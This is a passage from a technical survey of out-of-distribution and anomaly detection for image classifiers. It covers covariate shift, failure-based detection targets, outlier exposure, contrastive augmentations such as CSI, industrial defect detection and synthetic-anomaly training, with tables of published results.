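Catching every such shift is hard, though. Viviers and colleagues built a detector for this purpose, a generative model that learns which fine detail normally accompanies an image's coarse content. They tested it on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Its average AUROC rose from 65.9% at the mildest strength to 81.7% at the strongest. It beat the other generative models in the comparison, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of uncorrupted images, it would still accept 61.7% of the corrupted ones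 overall (FPR95).

A rule that flags all covariate shift also discards correct answers, and how many depends on the task model. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, compared classifiers on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in other styles, such as drawings. A standard network classified 36.2% of the pictures correctly, a network of similar size pretrained on captioned web images (CLIP) 60.6%, and a larger CLIP model 87.7%. Rejecting every picture would therefore discard correct answers on most of them if the task model were the larger CLIP model, but with the standard network, accepting every picture would let through wrong answers on nearly two thirds.

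Detectors based on the better models also flagged fewer of the shifted images. With a threshold on the largest class probability set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R images for the standard network and 96.1% for the largest CLIP model. An engineer who wanted every drawing flagged would consider the CLIP detector worse, although most of the additional answers it accepted were correct.

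### Flagging what the task model gets wrong

Averly and Chao propose to settle the dispute by considering only whether the deployed model is right. The detector should accept an input x when the model's answer f(x) matches the correct answer y, and flag it otherwise. Inputs from new classes always count as errors, while a drawing of a dog may be an error for one model and not for another. Accepting all covariate shift is then right only if the model classifies every shifted input correctly, and rejecting all of it only if the model gets every one wrong.

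Guérin and colleagues propose the same thing under the name "out-of-model-scope detection", where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) also defines out-of-distribution inputs in terms of both the input distribution and the model.

The change of target matters because even a perfect OOD detector misses some of the model's errors. Take 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a copy of each at brightness factor 3. At the accuracies given above, the classifier gets 630 of the originals and 4,480 of the bright copies wrong. A perfect detector, which flags every bright copy and no original, would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors (88%), but it would also reject 5,520 correct answers. Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors in 54 combinations of network and test set. Even when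 the shifted inputs were new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, and it did worse on covariate shift.

Which detector looks best also depends on what it must flag. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and got different rankings depending on whether the goal was to find shifted inputs or wrong answers. Averly and Chao found that the largest class probability was generally best at separating right from wrong answers on both normal and covariate-shifted images, while no score was consistently best at detecting new classes. They also found that new classes and errors on normal images were harder to detect with a more accurate network. That network was trained for longer, with extra augmentation and other changes, so augmentation may not be the cause.

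An engineer who adopts this target can make two easy changes. The first is to set the threshold to accept 95% of the normal inputs that the model classifies correctly, instead of 95% of all normal inputs. Misclassified inputs tend to look unusual, so excluding them allows a stricter threshold. When Averly and Chao did this, detection of new classes improved with all five scores they tested. The second is to remove misclassified training images from the detector's reference data. Guérin and colleagues tried this on a simple detector that accepts any input whose features fall inside the range seen in training. It then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and 68% of its flags were still real errors.

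Viviers and colleagues object that the definition gives each model its own rules for rejecting data, even when the models work on the same images, and that it doesn't help someone whose main concern is the shift itself. A model can also guess correctly by luck, in which case a photograph too blurred to diagnose counts as within scope. The definition works better for measuring a detector on a large labelled test set than for deciding what to do with a single photograph.

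### The sensitive-robust dilemma

A team that decides to flag new classes and have the task model handle covariate shift needs a network that reacts to a fox but ignores a change in lighting. Li and colleagues' criticism of confidence and distance scores applies here too, and they argue that the usual fixes do not solve the problem.

Detection improves slowly as models get larger. A linear classifier trained on labelled features from both normal and new classes still had more than 5% AUROC error on a difficult ImageNet test, even when the features came from a very large network pretrained on web-scale data. Adding an "anything else" class works only when its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. For example, a network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but did poorly on hamsters and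 mice.

The repair that does most for new classes is outlier exposure, which shows the network examples of other things during training and rewards it for being unsure about them. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with the loss

E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E[ℓ(f(x′), u)],

where ℓ is cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), x′ is an outlier, u gives each of the ten classes equal probability, and α was 0.5. The outliers came from TIN-597, a collection of photographs of other objects. Detection improved on most of the six collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. Accuracy on the normal test images fell, and accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10% across the test sets, which included CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption.

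Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this conflict the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and prove a theorem about it for detectors that use the largest class probability. In simplified notation, the theorem states that

G ≥ C − √2 · √(R − log K) − 2d.

G is the classifier's average cross-entropy loss on covariate-shifted inputs, and K is the number of known classes. R is the average outlier loss, the second expectation in the formula above, on the new classes met in use. Its minimum is log K, which it reaches when the network gives every class equal probability. As the network becomes less sure about new classes, R approaches log K, the square root shrinks, and the lower limit on G rises towards C − 2d.

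The term d measures how differently classifiers of a given design can behave on covariate-shifted inputs and on inputs from new classes. For any two classifiers, we can calculate the average distance between their predictions on covariate-shifted inputs and subtract the same average for new classes. The term d is the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers. If d is small, a network that is unsure about new classes will tend to be unsure about covariate-shifted inputs as well. C is a constant that depends on the classifier design and on the two kinds of input.

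The theorem's lower limit is informative only if d is small, and d is large when the new classes look nothing like the shifted inputs. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption that d is small on the grounds that new classes are so varied that some will look much like known objects in bad conditions. The theorem also concerns loss, and a higher loss need not mean lower accuracy, because a classifier can spread its probability thinly and still rank the right class first. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument less formally to the energy score, which is computed from the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities. They leave out detectors that have a separate output branch.

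The table shows how large the conflict can be in their experiments. It gives accuracy on test images with added random noise and FPR95 for new classes. "Decoupled" is the method they propose to avoid the conflict.

| Known classes | Outliers in training | Training method | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | Ordinary | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet | Outlier exposure | 72.57% | 6.63% |
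| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet | Decoupled | 88.01% | 5.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | Outlier exposure | 80.51% | 11.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | Decoupled | 87.93% | 6.87% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | None | Ordinary | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Other ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 74.75% | 53.62% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Other ImageNet classes | Decoupled | 75.59% | 49.14% |

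Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images by 7 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet classes it barely lowered accuracy but also improved detection much less. The results also depend on the weight of the penalty. When Zhang and colleagues varied this weight for the energy score on CIFAR-10, the smallest weight cut FPR95 from 20.57% to 14.69% and left the error rate on noisy images at about 9.5%. The largest weight cut FPR95 to 6.11% but raised the error rate to 24.38%. A team that measures both FPR95 and the error rate on noisy images can therefore improve detection somewhat before accuracy drops.

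Decoupled Uncertainty Learning separates the classifier's average prediction from the spread of possible predictions around it, which a single list of class probabilities cannot do. The network's outputs become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible probability lists. With three classes, the parameters (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both average to 80%, 10% and 10%, so the classifier makes the same prediction with the same confidence. The second set spreads much more widely around that average, and the detector uses the spread as its score. Starting from a trained classifier, the method widens the spread on outliers and penalises any change in the average prediction, so training does not push the classifier to become less confident on noisy images.

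This weakens the claim that detection must reduce robustness, since the conflict came from using one quantity for both. The method still needs outliers for training, and it is meant to flag only new classes, not noisy photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

### Sorting alterations into "ignore" and "flag"

Under the failure-based definition, an invariance is safe when the alteration preserves the correct answer. Suppose the task model gives the same answer for x and its altered copy T(x). If the correct answer is also the same, the model is as accurate on altered inputs as on normal ones, and a detector that treats them alike does no harm. If the correct answer changes, every input the model got right before the alteration becomes an error after it. A detection score built on the same features stays the same, so the detector misses these errors.

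An engineer can apply this to the list of augmentations and likely shifts, taking each alteration at several sizes and asking three questions:

1. Does the alteration change the correct answer, or hide what a person would need to find it? Someone who knows the task should judge this from pairs of original and altered images. If so, the alteration goes under "flag".
2. Does the task model's accuracy drop? This takes a labelled test set and an accuracy floor chosen in advance. Sizes that push accuracy below the floor go under "flag".
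3. Can the alteration, or anything else that changes the same property, happen in use? If it can't, the detector doesn't need a rule for it.

With an accuracy floor of 80%, the brightness results of Guérin and colleagues would put factor 2 under "ignore" and factors 3 and 4 under "flag". The right floor depends partly on how much harm a false alarm does. Guérin and colleagues mention a similar accuracy-based definition and note that it describes a set of images, not a single one. About one answer in five is still wrong at factor 2, so "ignore" means only that the detector need not react to the brightness itself. The classifier's confidence may still help identify some of the wrong answers.

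The question of whether a shift can occur in use should cover the property that an augmentation varies, as well as the particular alteration it makes. No camera swaps every colour for its opposite, but training with such a strong hue augmentation can teach the encoder to ignore hue altogether. The detector then also misses the yellowing of a patient's skin, which does happen.

The instrument faults that concern Viviers and colleagues belong under "flag" even though the answer and the accuracy hold up. If the team wants to hear about a failing sensor, it should list the signs of failure separately, so that nobody later moves them to "ignore" because accuracy looks fine.

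### Skin photographs and traffic signs

The same alteration can belong in different columns for different tasks. The table covers mirror-flipping, colour change and rotation for Roy and colleagues' skin classifier and for a hypothetical car camera that reads traffic signs and lights. The "ignore" entries assume that the task model stays accurate on the altered images, which a real team would have to measure.

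| Alteration | Skin photograph | Traffic signs and lights |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror flip | Ignore: the diagnosis is the same, and some phones mirror their pictures | Flag: "keep left" becomes "keep right" |
| Slight colour change | Ignore: cameras and room lights differ | Ignore: dusk and street lamps tint the scene |
| Strong colour change | Flag: it can hide or imitate redness | Flag: a red light can look amber |
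| Rotation by a few degrees | Ignore: people hold cameras at odd angles | Ignore: the car leans and the road slopes |
| Quarter turn | Ignore: a skin lesion has no fixed upright position | Flag: an "ahead only" arrow points to the side |

Mirror-flipping is harmless for the skin classifier only because the classifier's task is to name a condition. If the system also had to record which arm the lesion was on, flipping the image would change the answer. Orientation matters in other medical tasks too. A chest X-ray that looks mirrored, with the heart on the wrong side, could be mislabelled or could come from a patient with a rare condition in which the heart is on the right.

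A mirrored "keep left" sign looks like an ordinary "keep right" sign, so a detector given only the sign cannot detect the flip. Detecting a mirrored camera feed requires other evidence from the scene, such as backwards lettering. Flip augmentation creates a more likely problem. Signs collected in a country that drives on the right will include many "keep right" signs and few or no "keep left" signs. If training makes the encoder represent a sign and its mirror image the same way, a car taken to Britain may misread "keep left" as "keep right", and the detector will not flag the sign as unfamiliar.

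The procedure should consider the size of a shift as well as its type. Rotating a sign by a few degrees leaves it readable, but a quarter turn clockwise makes an "ahead only" arrow look like an order to turn right, and loose signs do sometimes slip round on their posts. With a single entry for "rotation", the detector would either flag the slight tilt from every bump in the road or miss the slipped sign.

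Colour in skin photographs has no such clean boundary. A warm lamp and jaundice can both turn a picture yellow by a similar amount, so no limit on the amount of yellowing separates the harmless cause from the harmful one. Flagging all but the slightest yellowing is safer, though it will send some badly lit photographs to a clinician. The alternative is to include a reference in the picture, such as a white card, which looks yellow under a warm lamp but is unaffected by the patient's jaundice.

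## Choosing which alterations the encoder treats as the same

Once a team has sorted its alterations into "ignore" and "flag", it has to build that list into the encoder. Contrastive learning makes this fairly direct, because the engineer decides which altered copies of an image the encoder should match. Each alteration can be an aligned augmentation, a shifting augmentation, or left out of training. Aligning everything under "ignore" and shifting everything under "flag" doesn't always work, because detection collapses without certain aligned augmentations, and some alterations make a detector worse when used as shifting augmentations.

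### The SimCLR loss, term by term

The SimCLR loss trains the network to pick out the second copy of a picture from among all the other copies in the batch. Each candidate has a weight exp(sim/τ), where sim is its cosine similarity to the first copy and τ is the temperature, a constant. The loss is the negative logarithm of the second copy's share of the total weight, so it is zero when the share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks.

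Suppose a batch holds two copies of a horse and two of a car, and τ is 0.5. The first horse copy has a similarity of 0.9 to the other horse copy, and of 0.3 and 0.1 to the car copies. The weights are 6.05, 1.82 and 1.22, so the other horse copy has 67% of the total weight and the loss is 0.41.

Now suppose the engineer aligns rotation, and the second horse copy is upside down. An encoder that hasn't learned to ignore rotation might give the two horses a similarity of only 0.2. The match's share falls to 33% and the loss rises to 1.11. Training lowers the loss by raising that similarity, which creates a blind spot for upside-down horses.

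Raising a similarity by 0.2 multiplies its weight by 1.5 at a temperature of τ = 0.5 and by 7.4 at τ = 0.1. Chen and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet at four temperatures and fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's features. Accuracy was highest at τ = 0.1 (64.4%), compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

A batch of N images gives each copy one match and 2(N − 1) non-matches, or 16,382 for the largest batch (N = 8,192). The loss treats all non-matches alike, so it pushes images of two different horses apart just as it does images of a horse and a car.

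### Contrasting shifted instances

CSI, the method of Tack and colleagues, keeps the SimCLR loss but treats rotated versions of a picture as different images. Each training picture enters the batch in four versions, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each version gets two random copies made with the usual cropping, flipping and colour changes. The loss still matches two copies of an upright horse, but it pushes an upright copy away from an upside-down one. Tack and colleagues call this the con-SI loss, for "contrasting shifted instances".

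In the example, adding one upside-down horse with a similarity of 0.8 to the non-matches cuts the match's share from 67% to 43% and roughly doubles the loss, to 0.84. If the encoder moves the upside-down horse to a similarity of 0, the loss falls to 0.51. This pressure to separate the two is weaker in a real batch. The paper's batches held 512 pictures, counting each rotated version separately, with two copies of each. Each copy therefore had 1,022 non-matches, and only six of them showed the same picture at another angle.

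The cls-SI loss, for "classifying shifted instances", makes the encoder's task more explicit. A linear layer on top of the encoder has to name the angle of each copy, and the loss is the average of −log p(S), where p(S) is the probability it gives to the correct angle S. The full training loss is

L_CSI = L_con-SI + λ L_cls-SI,

with λ = 1 in all their experiments. Both parts contributed. On one-class CIFAR-10, where the detector learns one class and has to flag the other nine, contrasting alone reached an AUROC of 91.6%, classifying alone 88.6%, and the two together 94.3%.

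The detector's basic score uses the projection head's output z(x):

s_con(x) = max_m sim(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖.

Here a high score means a normal input. The first factor is the similarity to the closest training image x_m, and the second is the length of the output vector. Tack and colleagues found that training gives normal images longer vectors even though the loss depends only on directions. They suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way to bring two copies closer in angle. Similarity alone reached 90.1% on one-class CIFAR-10, length alone 92.7%, and the product 93.3%.

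To compute the full score, the detector rotates the input image to each of the four angles. At each angle, it compares the image with training images rotated by the same amount and adds the angle classifier's raw output for that angle. An upside-down horse should score low at all four angles, because it is always half a turn away from the training horses it is compared with. A CSI detector should therefore react to rotated inputs, although this has not been measured in the published results.

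The detector also averages its score over 40 random crops and recolourings of the input. Using only four lowered the AUROC from 94.1% to 92.2%. The averaging probably makes the detector less sensitive to unusual colours, since it randomly changes the colours of every input before scoring.

### What the ablation measured

Tack and colleagues also trained plain SimCLR on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, which gave an average AUROC of 87.9% for detecting the other classes. They then added one alteration at a time, either as an aligned or as a shifting augmentation. The "OOD-ness" column instead gives the AUROC of plain SimCLR, trained without the alteration, for telling altered normal pictures from unaltered ones.

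| Added alteration | OOD-ness | Other classes, aligned | Other classes, shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SimCLR) | – | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffling patches of the image | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Cutting out a patch | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Random noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Edge filter | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

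Aligning rotation lowered the score by 11 points, while shifting it raised the score by 6. Patch shuffling followed the same pattern, and aligning blur changed almost nothing. The last two columns cover other object classes, not altered inputs. The 76.5% for aligned rotation means that a detector trained on horses became worse at rejecting cars and frogs, but it doesn't measure how often that detector would flag an upside-down horse.

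Removing an aligned augmentation can reduce detection performance far more than adding one. Without cropping, the AUROC fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, barely better than guessing. It was 78.8% without colour jitter and 78.4% without random conversion to greyscale. Cropping probably matters so much because two uncropped copies share the same layout, so the encoder can match them by their rough arrangement of shapes without learning what the picture shows. Removing cropping to make the detector sensitive to unusual framing may therefore leave it poor at detecting outliers in general.

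Tack and colleagues also tried keeping greyscale as a shifting augmentation, which trains the encoder to tell greyscale images from the originals. The AUROC was 88.3%, slightly above the starting point. This detector would probably flag images from a camera that had lost its colour, but it might miss a yellow tint because the encoder was still trained to treat colour-jittered images as the same.

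Some pairs of classes also score well below the 94.3% average. The CSI detector's AUROC was 67.0% when it was trained on cats and tested against dogs, 69.0% when trained on deer and tested against horses, and 72.3% when trained on trucks and tested against cars.

Shifting does not have to harm the task model. When class labels are available, Tack and colleagues treat each combination of class and rotation angle as its own class during contrastive training, so an upright horse and a horse on its side belong to different classes. On CIFAR-10, this raised classification accuracy from 93.0% with ordinary training to 94.8%. It also raised the AUROC for detecting images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, from 85.8% to 90.5%.

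### Can a detector see an alteration that the encoder has aligned?

A direct test would align rotation in training and then measure the AUROC between upright and rotated photographs. Tack and colleagues made this measurement for plain SimCLR, and their OOD-ness figure of 85.2% shows that an encoder trained without rotation can detect it. They did not repeat the measurement with rotation aligned, and neither did Chen and colleagues or the other studies of aligned and shifting augmentations.

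The closest evidence is a test of whether an encoder's features still contain the angle of rotation. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, a contrastive method that stores features from earlier batches to use as non-matches. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features to predict which of four angles a picture was rotated to. Its accuracy was 61.1% with the ordinary encoder and 43.3% with one trained to treat rotated copies as the same, where guessing gives 25%. That training removed about half of the accuracy above chance, so a detector using these features would probably be only partly blind to rotation.

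Rotating both copies of a picture by the same random angle gave 45.5%, nearly as low, even though the encoder never had to match a picture across two angles. Including rotated pictures in training may therefore be enough to remove much of a detector's sensitivity.

Leaving an alteration out of training does not guarantee that the encoder stays sensitive to it. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021) found that contrastive training with particular augmentations made features substantially invariant to those augmentations and to others in the same family. One family covers changes in appearance, and another covers changes in position or shape. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) compared seven ways of training on ImageNet and found that encoders trained without labels tended to be somewhat more invariant than supervised ones even to rotation and vertical flips, which none of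 them had trained on. A detector whose encoder was trained to ignore blur and colour jitter may therefore also be less sensitive to fog, even if fog was not used in training.

### Choosing the shifting augmentations

Tack and colleagues propose choosing shifting augmentations by their OOD-ness. This is the AUROC of a plain SimCLR detector, trained on the normal data, at separating altered normal images from unaltered ones. The alteration with the highest OOD-ness becomes the shifting augmentation. In their experiment, this rule correctly ranked rotation first and patch shuffling second. It was less reliable below that, ranking cutting out a patch third when it was fifth in benefit.

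The best choice depends on the data. In one test, the normal images were photographs of textures and the unusual ones were textiles. Gravel rotated by 90 degrees still looks like ordinary gravel, so the con-SI loss pushes apart images of the same kind, and the angle classifier can do no better than chance, which adds noise to the detection score. On this data, CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with random noise as the shifting augmentation did better. Tack and colleagues point out that images of steel and textiles and aerial images of land often lack a natural upright position too.

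Other rules also rely on how different the altered images look. *Enhancing Anomaly Detection Generalization through Knowledge Exposure* (2024) measures how far each alteration moves images from the normal data, then trains the encoder to treat the alterations that move them least as the same and those that move them most as different. *Two Is Better Than One* (2024) requires that altered images practically never look like originals, and that originals practically never look like altered images. It suggests that vertical flips and colour inversion meet these conditions on many datasets, but that evening out an image's brightness values may or may not.

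Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Rotation in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that even one rule per dataset is too coarse, because a flower seen from above looks much the same at any angle but a car does not. They decide for each image whether to treat a rotated copy as the same or as different.

These rules do not depend on whether an alteration changes the correct answer. Slight yellowing barely changes a skin photograph, so a rule based on distance would align it, though it can be a sign of jaundice. A strong colour cast from a clinic's lamps changes the picture much more, and a detector that learned to treat it as different would flag every patient at that clinic. It is safer to start from the "ignore" and "flag" lists and use OOD-ness only to choose among alterations under "flag". This rules out treating rotation as a shifting alteration for the skin classifier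 but makes quarter turns a good candidate for traffic signs.

A benchmark of new classes can also understate the value of a shifting augmentation. Adding blur to rotation raised the AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 by only 0.35 points. It also doubles the work, because each picture needs blurred and unblurred versions at all four angles. A team that needs its detector to flag images from a dirty lens might still accept the extra work.

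### Compact features instead of shifting augmentations

Shifting augmentations partly compensate for a weakness of the SimCLR loss, which pushes all images apart, even those of the same class. In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for far longer than usual. Detection performance peaked within a few hundred epochs and then declined markedly, while a linear classifier fitted to the features stayed about as accurate.

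They attribute the decline to normal features spreading out during training. After scaling to length one, every feature vector is a point on a sphere. As training continues, the normal points spread more evenly over the sphere, so an unusual input is increasingly likely to land near one of them. They fitted a distribution with a parameter for how tightly the points cluster and found that the clustering weakened steadily.

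Their remedy is to scale the encoder's features to length one before they enter the projection head, which keeps the features of normal pictures closer together. They also tried this with SimSiam, which learns only from matching pairs. The table gives the AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10, with clean training data and with 10% of the training pictures drawn from other classes.

| Training method | Clean data | 10% contaminated |
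|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| SimCLR, compact | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| SimCLR, compact, with shifting augmentations | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| SimSiam | 89.5 | 83.2 |
| SimSiam, compact | 91.7 | 86.3 |

The improvement matters most when the training data contain unnoticed anomalies, as factory data easily can. When Yousef and colleagues also added up scores from several layers, compact SimSiam reached 92.5% on clean data and 88.5% on contaminated data, against 94.3% and 84.5% for CSI. Compact SimSiam needs one pass through the network to score an image, while CSI needs 160. Training still takes a lot of computation, since SimSiam ran for 4,000 passes through the data. CSI ran for 1,000, but each pass covered four versions of every image.

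The method suits textures and other data without an upright position because it makes no assumption about rotation. It does not remove the blind spots that come from aligned augmentations, because the encoder still learns to match altered copies of each picture.

### Separate parts for separate invariances

Xiao and colleagues train one network to treat altered pictures both as the same and as different, which avoids having to choose. If the alterations are rotation and colour change, the method makes four copies of each picture. The first is the reference, the second has its own random angle and colours, the third shares the reference's angle but not its colours, and the fourth shares the reference's colours but not its angle.

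Three small heads sit on a shared encoder. The general head learns to match all four copies, so its output is insensitive to both alterations. The rotation head matches the reference only with the copy at the same angle and treats the other two as non-matches, so its output is sensitive to rotation but not to colour. The colour head does the reverse. Because all three heads use the encoder's output, the encoder has to keep information about both angle and colour. The training loss is the average over the heads.

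With rotation included this way, the linear classifier predicted the rotation angle correctly 65.2% of the time, compared with 43.3% after ordinary alignment. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes was 80.2%, compared with 81.0% for the encoder trained without rotation and 79.4% for the one that aligned rotated images. On photographs of 1,010 species, where colour can distinguish one bird from another, joining the outputs of heads trained on colour and rotation gave an accuracy of 46.1%, compared with 36.2% for the ordinary encoder. The extra copies pass only through a part of the network that needs no gradients, so they add little computation to training.

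These experiments measured classification, not detection. A detector could in principle use the rotation head while the task model uses the general one, so the diagnosis would ignore the angle but the detector would still respond to it. However, any system that uses the sensitive features becomes vulnerable to the alterations they encode. When Xiao and colleagues gave their classifier texture-sensitive features, its accuracy on corrupted images fell from 48.0% to 44.1%, although rotation-sensitive features raised it to 52.6%.

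*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) uses a lighter version. It adds a small network that takes the encoder's features for two altered copies and must produce an output that varies with the alteration. The projection head's output stayed about as invariant as before, which suggests that a large encoder can hold both information about the alteration and information that doesn't depend on it.

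### Only as much invariance as normal parts need

Factory inspection systems often skip contrastive training and use an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs. The invariance then comes from how the detector compares images, so an engineer can change it without retraining. Schönfeld, Meert and Blockeel (2025) adjust invariance to position this way in *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection*.

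The detector divides each image into a grid of 62 by 62 locations and takes a feature vector at each. The anomaly score for a location is the distance from its vector to the nearest one in a few hundred normal images, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole image. The designer must choose where in the normal images to search. SPADE, an earlier method, searches only the same location, so a part that sits slightly off-centre looks abnormal. PatchCore, a popular successor, searches every location, so a correct component in the wrong place could match a normal one perfectly. This makes misplacement a likely blind spot.

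Schönfeld and colleagues search a small window around each location. A five-by-five window tolerates movement of about 4% of the image's height or width, and they used seven by seven for their main results. They reason that parts on a production line appear in nearly the same place in every image, so normal images show only small movements.

The table gives the AUROC for finding defective items on MVTec and on VisA, a similar benchmark with twelve kinds of object. EfficientAD is a more elaborate method that trains a network for each product.

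| Method | Position tolerance | MVTec | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | None | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| PatchCore | Anywhere in the image | 96.8 | 93.0 |
| Local window | A few per cent | 98.2 | 95.3 |
| EfficientAD | Learned | 98.7 | 97.2 |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages PatchCore because Schönfeld and colleagues gave it a smaller store of normal examples than usual and ran every method on a small pretrained network without the usual cropping. The window method needs no training beyond storing features, but a wider window and more normal images both slow down each test.

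It does worse where the assumption about movement doesn't hold. It scored 81.0% on images of many randomly arranged capsules, against 89.3% for EfficientAD, and 82.6% against 95.0% on one type of macaroni. Widening the search window can't fix this because the pieces are also rotated, and searching nearby locations only compensates for movement. An alternative is to rotate every object into a standard position before comparing, but Schönfeld and colleagues warn that this can remove the evidence when the defect is a skewed part.

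### Large pretrained encoders

A team that adopts a large pretrained encoder inherits the invariances the encoder learned in training, and these differ a great deal between encoders. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) froze each encoder and trained a small network to map the features of artificially damaged images back to normal features. The detector flags an image when this correction is large. With one normal training image of each kind of object, its AUROC on MVTec was 96.1% with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone, 79.0% with CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and 73.1% with WideResNet, an older network.

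CLIP's low score does not show which alterations it ignores, because the encoders also differ in size, training data and how much fine detail they keep. Results also depend on which layer the detector reads. DINOv3 worked best at layer 10 and did worse at layer 6 and the final layer, 12.

Strong results on factory images do not carry over to every kind of data. Yousef and colleagues tested pretrained encoders on photographs of house numbers, treating one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The encoders, including one pretrained on a billion images, reached AUROCs between 61% and 70%. A compact SimSiam that the researchers trained from scratch on the digits reached 94.9%. The pretrained encoders predate DINOv3, so a newer one may do better. A team with unusual images still needs to compare a pretrained encoder with one trained on its own data before relying on the pretrained one.

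Pretraining also leaves familiar problems with orientation and lighting. Zhai and colleagues show a defective screw that their detector missed because it lay at an angle absent from the training images, and a candle whose defect nearly vanished under a different exposure. The detector also flagged harmless stains on the platform under a circuit board. The two misses happened even though the encoder had not been trained to ignore anything specific to screws or candles. In both, a harmless change in angle or light accompanied a real defect, so testing the change or the defect alone would not reveal the problem.

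## Training on synthetic anomalies and what they leave out

CSI trains an encoder to separate rotated images from upright ones. Many anomaly detectors go further and use altered normal images as examples of anomalies. Their blind spots come from the changes these synthetic anomalies leave out, because training never rewards the network for reacting to them.

Suppose normal inputs have two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The synthetic anomalies are the same except that x₁ has a mean of 4. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier scores an input by its log-odds of being synthetic, which are 4x₁ − 8, so x₂ has no effect on the score. An input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10 scores −8, the same as the most typical normal input, although its squared Mahalanobis distance from the normal mean is 100. An input with x₁ = −4 scores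 −24, so the detector ranks it as more normal than nearly all the normal data.

In the early 2000s, researchers tried scattering artificial anomalies evenly over all possible inputs, which would in theory teach a detector the whole boundary of the normal data. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, point out that this takes far too many examples when inputs have many dimensions. Even if each colour value in a pixel had only two levels, the number of possible 32-by-32 colour pictures would have 925 digits. Current methods instead use a few kinds of altered picture, which amounts to guessing what real anomalies will look like.

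### Three detectors and 420 tasks

Yoo and colleagues tested how much that guess matters, using three detectors that learn from an alteration, aug, in different ways.

The denoising autoencoder learns to undo the alteration. Its loss is

Σ ‖f(aug(x)) − x‖²,

summed over the normal training pictures x. In use, the score is the reconstruction error. Normal pictures should come out almost unchanged, while the network "repairs" pictures that look altered, which makes the error large.

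The augmentation predictor makes K versions of each image, such as its four quarter-turn rotations, and learns to identify each version. Its loss has the same form as CSI's cls-SI loss, −log p summed over all versions, where p is the probability the network gives the correct version. To score a new input, the detector makes the same K versions, adds up the network's outputs for the correct answers, and negates the sum. An input gets a high score when the network can't identify its versions.

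DeepSAD maps each picture to a point and uses the loss

Σ ( ‖f(x) − c‖ + 1/‖f(aug(x)) − c‖ ),

where c is the average position of the training pictures. The first term pulls normal pictures towards c and the second pushes altered ones away. The score is the squared distance from c.

Two of the detectors have a version that uses no alteration. The denoising autoencoder becomes an ordinary autoencoder, and DeepSAD without its second term becomes Deep SVDD.

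In 360 of the 420 tasks, one real class from a dataset of digits, clothing, house numbers or CIFAR-10 pictures was normal, and another was the anomaly. The other 60 were controlled tests on house numbers and CIFAR-10, in which the anomalies were normal pictures altered by blacking out a patch (cutout), flipping them top to bottom, or inverting their colours. These tests show whether it helps to train on the alteration that produces the anomalies. Yoo and colleagues tried 13 alterations in training.

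### Matched and mismatched alterations

In the paper's main illustration, where the anomalies were flipped pictures, a detector trained on flips reached an AUROC of 98% and one trained on cutouts reached 67%. That example is more favourable than most. The table gives average AUROC (%) on CIFAR-10, where "new classes" means real anomalies from another class.

| Detector | Trained on | Cutout anomalies | Flipped anomalies | Inverted anomalies | New classes |
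|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | Cutout | 97.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| Denoising autoencoder | Flip | 77.1 | 86.5 | 77.2 | 69.1 |
| Denoising autoencoder | Inversion | 74.6 | 66.3 | 97.0 | 69.0 |
| DeepSAD | Cutout | 99.9 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| DeepSAD | Flip | 72.7 | 87.6 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| DeepSAD | Inversion | 67.4 | 65.9 | 97.3 | 69.5 |
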